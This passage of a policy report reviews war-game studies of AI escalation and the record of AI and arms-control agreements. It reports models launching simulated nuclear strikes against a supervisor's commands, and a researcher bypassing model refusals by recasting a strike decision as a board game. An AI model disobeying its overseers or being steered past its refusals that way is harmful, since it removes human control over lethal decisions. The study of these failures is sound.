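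A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases. Restraint in a crisis also does not always carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

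Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines, so it is not necessarily a fault. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

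### Can instructions and settings restrain a model?

Elbaum and Panter found that simple changes can reduce escalation considerably. They repeated part of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack. One change was lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Another was adding a short instruction, such as to think about ways to de-escalate before acting.

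| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from an already small number, roughly six across ten simulations, to zero. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, and the study did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless set-up makes escalation worse, but results from a single small model are weak evidence about the systems a government would buy.

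Other instructions can undo a model's restraint by accident. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

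Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, and the model's Japanese reasoning did mention moral costs absent from the prompt. But language made little difference to five of the nine models, which launched in most runs, so it would be unwise to rely on Japanese as a safeguard. More usefully, the results show that an instruction with no obvious connection to safety more than doubled the launch rate.

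Even an explicit order may not prevent escalation. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues gave the models the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 then became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because protecting American lives was listed first.

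### How closely do the games resemble a crisis?

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with wildly different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in a written scenario | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader in a long crisis | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader in a long crisis | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 100% of games |
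| Touchent, in English | Adviser on one move in a board game | Launched in 100% of runs |

No single figure can therefore describe how dangerous the model is. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and gave them nothing to fear from launching. Several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a game. Their refusal was a safeguard, and the game framing was enough to get around it. Payne described one of the leaders in his test as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some models cited that description when they escalated.

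Another limitation is that the tests make models choose from a fixed list of responses. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined or qualified options already on the list, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers could also ask for more information, which matters a great deal when the danger is a false alarm.

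Human players can also start nuclear wars in games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Without people playing the same game, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, but their game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the newer GPT-4o matched them on only 9. The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people, as their choices did not change significantly when the players were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

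Models do not escalate in every game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but at first avoided war, which surprised the researchers. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies, and the newer versions could be calmer or more aggressive.

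The largest gap in these studies is that none measured how a frightened official responds to a fluent, well-argued recommendation to strike. Payne's models acted on their own choices, and the people in the aircraft experiments received only a one-word opinion about a picture. Some commanders would apparently welcome such recommendations. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that Schneider told Politico of hearing commanders ask for an AI that could use war-game results to offer a solution in a crisis.

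Models may also influence officials long before a crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. The institute ran the game to test whether the AI could behave credibly as a state. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners who repeatedly see simulations favour a first strike will carry that expectation into real assessments. If the models escalate because of how someone wrote the rules, planners could come to fear aggression that a real adversary would not show.

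### Consequences for safeguards and for pledges

Armed forces should test people and software together, at the speed they would have to work in a crisis. Instructors who plant software errors in training exercises could also count how many the crew catches. That would give the event tree a figure measured on the crews who would do the task in a crisis. Crews should also practice on cases in which the software is right and their own first judgment is wrong, since the cadets' training did not fix that problem.

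A model that advises on escalation needs many repeated tests, with and without deadlines and in different national roles. It needs retesting whenever its maker updates it or someone rewrites its instructions. The software could also run each question several times and show the user any disagreement. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same flaw can affect every run. A low temperature setting can also hide a model's uncertainty by making it repeat one answer.

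A pledge of human control would still be worth having because it would rule out a launch by machine. But it would not prevent the mistakes in the human experiments, where every participant who followed wrong advice had complete control over the final answer. The same may be true of the Minab strike, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which made the model that Maven reportedly used, said in June that a human makes the final decision on such strikes. To address these mistakes, an agreement would have to cover the conditions of the decision, such as a minimum time for review, a source of information separate from the AI, or a required rate at which reviewers catch planted errors. A state could measure that rate in its own exercises, but its rivals would have to trust the result it reported.

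## What have governments agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear forces. Governments have made only political commitments, most of them a sentence or two long. Nearly all promise that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but they differ in how much of the process before a launch order they cover. That difference matters because the most plausible AI errors would affect the warning and advice a leader receives rather than the order itself.

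### From a joint pledge to a series of summits

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in 2022, in a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to detecting an attack and briefing a president. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough, so an officer who glances at a machine's assessment and passes it on might count as involved.

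In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States presented a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI. The draft repeated the nuclear pledge, but the final version that November left it out. The remaining text is general guidance. For example, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, armed forces should train people to recognise automation bias, and operators should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration is not legally binding.

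*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that 54 other countries support the declaration. China and Russia are not among them. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in October 2025 that the Trump administration had not withdrawn the declaration but that its principles seemed to get little attention in Washington.

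The Hague meeting also began a series of summits on responsible military AI, each with its own non-binding text. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a modest "call to action" in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that included human control over nuclear use. China did not sign it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. Support may have fallen because the texts became more specific, or because the American government had changed.

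### What Biden and Xi agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, after what CNAS describes as a year of difficult diplomacy, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had publicly joined the United States in taking this position. The commitment is political and has no legal force. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a valuable first step.

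The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. A leader who ordered a launch because of a false warning from AI would still have kept the promise. The statement also does not limit software that tracks submarines or picks targets for conventional strikes. The promise the United States made with its main rival is therefore much narrower than the one it made with its allies.

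The narrow scope probably made agreement possible. Both countries have been exploring AI for NC3, and RSIS considers it unrealistic to expect them to limit that work while relations are this poor. Biden and Xi ruled out automated launch, which neither government appeared to want. The promise still has some value, because a later leader who wanted it would have to break the promise in public.

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

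The UN General Assembly began discussing military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution covers much more than the Biden-Xi statement because it demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.

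The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It asks states to explain, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put these policies into practice. It does not ban AI from any part of NC3. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* sets out how they voted and the reasons that six of them gave:

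| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other recognised nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |
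| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |

Eight states voted against the text in committee, and only two of them, Argentina and Burundi, had no nuclear weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

These votes do not show that the nuclear powers reject human control. Britain and France opposed a text that cites their own pledge, and the United States opposed one that cites the Biden-Xi statement. India abstained, but it told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that human judgment must remain central to nuclear decisions (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*).

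The three Western states raised a fair objection to the text, which mentions possible benefits of AI for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for early warning or command. Mexico could fix that by adding one sentence, for instance saying that better analysis might prevent false alarms. But that might not win the three states' votes. RSIS suspects the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

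The resolution is also vague about what a government would have to do to comply. It does not specify, for instance, whether an operator who reviews the output of today's semi-automated warning tools has "control" of them, or what the operator would need to be able to see or change.

On the same day, the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which suggests that its objection to the narrower one goes beyond wording. The broader resolution mainly set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the other opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained.

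The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats explained the change by saying they feared a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. A government that objects to talks on those grounds is unlikely to accept a nuclear text just because it mentions AI's benefits.

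The 2025 nuclear resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. That November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). These usually include chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. The 2025 vote remains the best guide to the positions of the nine nuclear-armed states.

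### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Mexico can keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but only the nuclear-armed states can change how their forces work. The United States and China have done little to build on their 2024 statement. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. CNAS reported in May 2026 that the two sides had not discussed it in depth and had held no follow-up talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested that AI might come up during Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The two armed forces had also recently resumed direct talks, which could provide a channel for discussing it.

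Any discussion of AI in Beijing did not lead to sustained talks on nuclear forces. In September 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. He described the growing consensus on the principle of human control as the best the world had so far. The 2026 contacts therefore seem to have added nothing substantial on nuclear AI to the single sentence from Lima.

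The American AI Action Plan focuses on winning a technological race and does not discuss how its policies apply to NC3. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses. RSIS asks whether these omissions reflect inattention or a deliberate attempt to keep an advantage through ambiguity. Inattention seems unlikely, at least for the United States, because the head of STRATCOM had discussed AI in nuclear systems before Congress only months earlier.

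### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have spent far longer negotiating over autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

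That seemed at least possible in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November should open negotiations on binding rules. The legal news service Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

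But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments disagreed, saying those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

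The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed just to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both the praise and the criticism have some basis, since the experts now have a document to produce and a deadline, but the two governments that resisted binding rules can do so again in 2028.

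Even a strong protocol would do little for nuclear command, because the convention covers only conventional weapons. The protocol might reduce the risk of an autonomous drone attacking a radar or command post that also serves nuclear forces. But it would probably not apply to software that proposes such a target for a person to approve, which falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

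Unlike the Geneva talks, an agreement on nuclear AI would not need the consent of 128 countries and could start with two. This advantage is limited because the United States and Russia, which held out in Geneva, have about 8,000 nuclear warheads between them by RSIS's figures, compared with about 600 for China. An agreement that included neither would leave out most of the world's nuclear weapons.

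### The ban treaty conference

Many countries without nuclear weapons have accepted a binding ban on them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021 and has 75 parties. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference, the parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They also warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the American radio station WGAU.

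This declaration covers the danger of using AI in early warning, which the Biden-Xi statement does not mention. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. Besides the treaty's parties, 72 countries attended as signatories or observers, so the appeal reached a much larger audience. Its effect on nuclear forces depends on whether pressure from these countries eventually persuades a nuclear-armed government.

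### Proposals for going further

Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, through coordinated statements or, ideally, a binding agreement. A binding agreement would be a notable change now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired.

However, making the promise binding would not by itself broaden it. Kimball's wording, like that of Biden and Xi, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that inform it. It is also unclear whether rivals could check that a state was complying.

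His other proposals would require more of states. Besides the technical talks on firebreaks, he wants them to give leaders more time by moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. He also wants them to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A state that accepted this would have to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for conventional attacks. Russia, for example, would need to rewrite the passage on drones in its 2024 doctrine.

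In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued the Rome Declaration. It calls on governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The signatories do not represent governments, so the declaration does not bind any state. Its appeal to AI companies is still useful, because military officials may not know how the newest models fail. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government may not welcome help from a company that also wants to set limits.

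CNAS proposes a smaller step that needs only two governments. Trump and Xi would reaffirm the 2024 statement, then have experts from both countries work out what human control means in practice. The talks would also cover conventional weapons, including what should happen if an autonomous vessel from one country collides with one from the other, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Over time, the two countries might agree on norms and standards.

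Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* also focuses on the United States and China, pairing an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Chinese contribution is valuable because most proposals in this debate come from Western institutions, and Beijing may be more willing to consider an idea that a Chinese expert helped shape. But neither government would have to adopt any of these steps.

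The CNAS plan would require the two governments to do little more than attend talks and explain their policies. Critics of such talks say that any agreement would restrain the United States more than China, and they can point to China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal. CNAS agrees that this record calls for vigilance, but replies that the United States already has principles for military AI and could use the talks to send firm messages. This reply is convincing for the talks themselves, since a state gives up little by describing rules it already follows. It is less convincing for any limits the talks produce, because a state that complied could lose an advantage to one that did not.

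Limits on AI in nuclear operations may be relatively easy to accept now. Scharre and Depp say that integrating AI into these operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If so, the Pentagon could give up some uses before it comes to rely on them. Kimball, however, describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to bring AI into nuclear command, which would mean that this opportunity is already shrinking.

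Choosing between Kimball's binding commitment and CNAS's talks partly means deciding whether to agree first on a rule or on what its terms mean. A treaty that required "human control" without defining it would let each government decide what the words meant. Expert talks could produce a definition, but either side could ignore it. The talks are probably the better place to start, because a binding promise is much more useful once both sides know what would violate it.

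## Have states kept their arms-control commitments?

How much to expect from a promise about nuclear AI depends partly on what states did with earlier promises. Sceptics say that states break or abandon their arms-control agreements, but that complaint lumps together four outcomes:

- compliance, when a state does what it promised for as long as the agreement lasts
- secret violation, when a state breaks the agreement while claiming to keep it
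- lawful withdrawal, when a state gives the notice that the agreement requires and then leaves
- expiry or suspension, when the agreement reaches its end date, or a state stops carrying out some of its duties without leaving

A secret violation usually harms a rival most, because the rival may hold back for years while the other side builds the forbidden weapon. A withdrawal gives the rival months to prepare, and an expiry date gives it years. Many agreements have had more than one of these outcomes, sometimes because the parties behaved differently from one another.

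Most public allegations of cheating come from the US government, which must report to Congress on the subject every year. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" only when the government has decided that a state broke a binding agreement, and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain unclear. It uses "adherence" for political commitments. These distinctions are careful, but the United States is a party to most of the agreements it is judging, and the report concludes that it met all of its own obligations in 2024. Some of the findings appear only in secret annexes.

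The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the department's report for offering little evidence. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise" and said it left out Washington's own "imperfect compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

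Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed 35 years of these assessments in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. He found that Moscow's record was poor during the Cold War, improved afterwards and then worsened again as tension returned. That may be true, but the United States also has more reason to look for and publicise violations when relations are bad.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

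The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. From 1974 it allowed each side one defended site with 100 interceptors. It also regulated part of NC3 by requiring new early-warning radars to stand on the border and face outward. Radars placed there are useful mainly for warning, whereas a large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors. Each side monitored the other by satellite, promised not to obstruct the other's satellites, and took complaints to a joint commission.

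In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union, by then under a new leader, agreed to tear down the radar, which had never entered service. The violation was easy to detect, but it took six years to get the Soviet Union to agree to correct it.

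The Soviet armed forces seem to have wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar for early warning and chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost more. Satellite photographs could show the radar's location but not the reason for it, and American officials had feared that it was the start of a nationwide missile defence.

The treaty ended because the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the country needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. President Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The Soviet Union had warned that an American withdrawal would justify leaving START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. But Russia stayed in START and later negotiated another treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

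A lawful withdrawal can still leave both sides worse off, and the harm from this one may have come later. Russia has since developed new delivery systems, which Putin says are meant to counter American missile defences. No treaty covered two of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Putin has an obvious interest, though, in blaming Washington for weapons that Russia might have built anyway.

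### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. Removing them gave Soviet leaders extra minutes to respond to a warning of attack, which better locks on weapons or more careful warning officers could not have done. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

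Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001.

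In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials eventually said they thought Russia had used this rule to hide the violation. They said it tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Each test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

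Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. American officials stayed away because seeing a container would not show them how far the missile could fly. Russia also made accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding. They are also interested parties, but several badly wanted to save the treaty, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

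The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it left that August. Within three weeks it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the kind the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but it dropped that pledge in August 2025, citing American deployments. Washington also had complaints beyond the 9M729, the Russian missile it said violated the treaty. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department had listed Russian violations or failures under nine agreements.

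Both sides thus complied with the INF Treaty in destroying their old missiles, but Russia probably violated it in secret, and the United States lawfully withdrew. The destroyed missiles were not rebuilt, and for about thirty years leaders in Europe and Moscow did not face most of the land-based weapons that could reach them fastest. Sceptics tend to remember the violation and the withdrawal more than these benefits.

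### New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry as many as 20, so either side could have had more than 1,550 weapons ready for use in a crisis without exceeding the limit. It did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, and RFE/RL points out that it did not limit China.

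The two countries exchanged data on their forces, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier and allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

An invented example shows what such inspections can detect. If a state puts extra warheads on a share *s* of its missiles, and inspectors choose missiles at random, then over *n* inspections:

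Chance of finding at least one overloaded missile = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 10% of the missiles carried extra warheads, ten inspections a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile in the first year and about an 88% chance within two years. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 10% in the first year and 40% after five years. Inspectors might miss a little cheating for a long time, but it would hardly change the balance between two forces of this size.

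Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, saying that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western attempts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons.

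The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and responded with what it described as lawful and reversible countermeasures. According to the U.S. State Department, it withheld its own data and notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing flight data from missile tests. It still kept to the treaty's limits. But the United States accepts suspension in other circumstances. In December 2023, after Russia had left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the United States suspended its own obligations under that treaty, citing a "fundamental change of circumstances" that included Russia's war in Ukraine.

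It is uncertain whether Russia obeyed the warhead limit to the end. The State Department said in January 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the department had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale excess. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that compliance could not be confirmed in three consecutive annual reports because inspectors had no access. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

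New START could be extended only once, for five years, and the US and Russian presidents did so in 2021. Russia later suspended the treaty, and its Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* blames "destructive steps" by the United States for the suspension. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and neither country broke a rule by letting it end. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

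Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the expired limits for as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, pointed out that the United States had reserve warheads that the president could deploy. Only Russia's conditional political commitment remains, with no inspections or data exchange to show whether either country is within the old limits.

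The two governments made little progress over the following months. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source saying there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement sets out no steps towards limits. But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first, which may leave some room for negotiation.

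### Biological and chemical weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia now holds.

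The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that it had existed. This was probably the largest secret violation of any modern arms-control treaty.

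The United States says that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive programme. As evidence, the State Department points to renovations at a military institute that once turned viruses into weapons, and to yearly declarations in which Russia says it has "nothing new to declare". Russia denies having a programme and accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian request to investigate that accusation. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute the American allegation either, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

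States negotiated much stronger checks for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. A member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site, though no member did in the treaty's first 25 years. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States on 7 July 2023. Together they had owned more than 60,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

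Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it did not declare everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the UN held the Syrian government responsible. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia called the investigation flawed and vetoed its renewal.

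In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, but President Bashar al-Assad still did not disclose the rest of its chemical weapons. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Even so, he could no longer use the chemicals that Syria had surrendered in 2013 and 2014.

In 2022 the United States also concluded that Russia, Iran and Myanmar had failed to meet their commitments on chemical weapons, according to Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The charge against Russia rests largely on the poisonings of a former spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, both with Novichok nerve agents. Russia denies responsibility for both. The OPCW confirmed what the poisons were, but not who used them.

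### The reciprocal reductions of 1991

After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. A treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures.

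These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, took more than ten thousand weapons out of service, including many of those that troops could most easily have lost or used without permission. The pledges didn't require legislative approval or agreement on definitions. Each president could begin at once and reverse course if the other did nothing.

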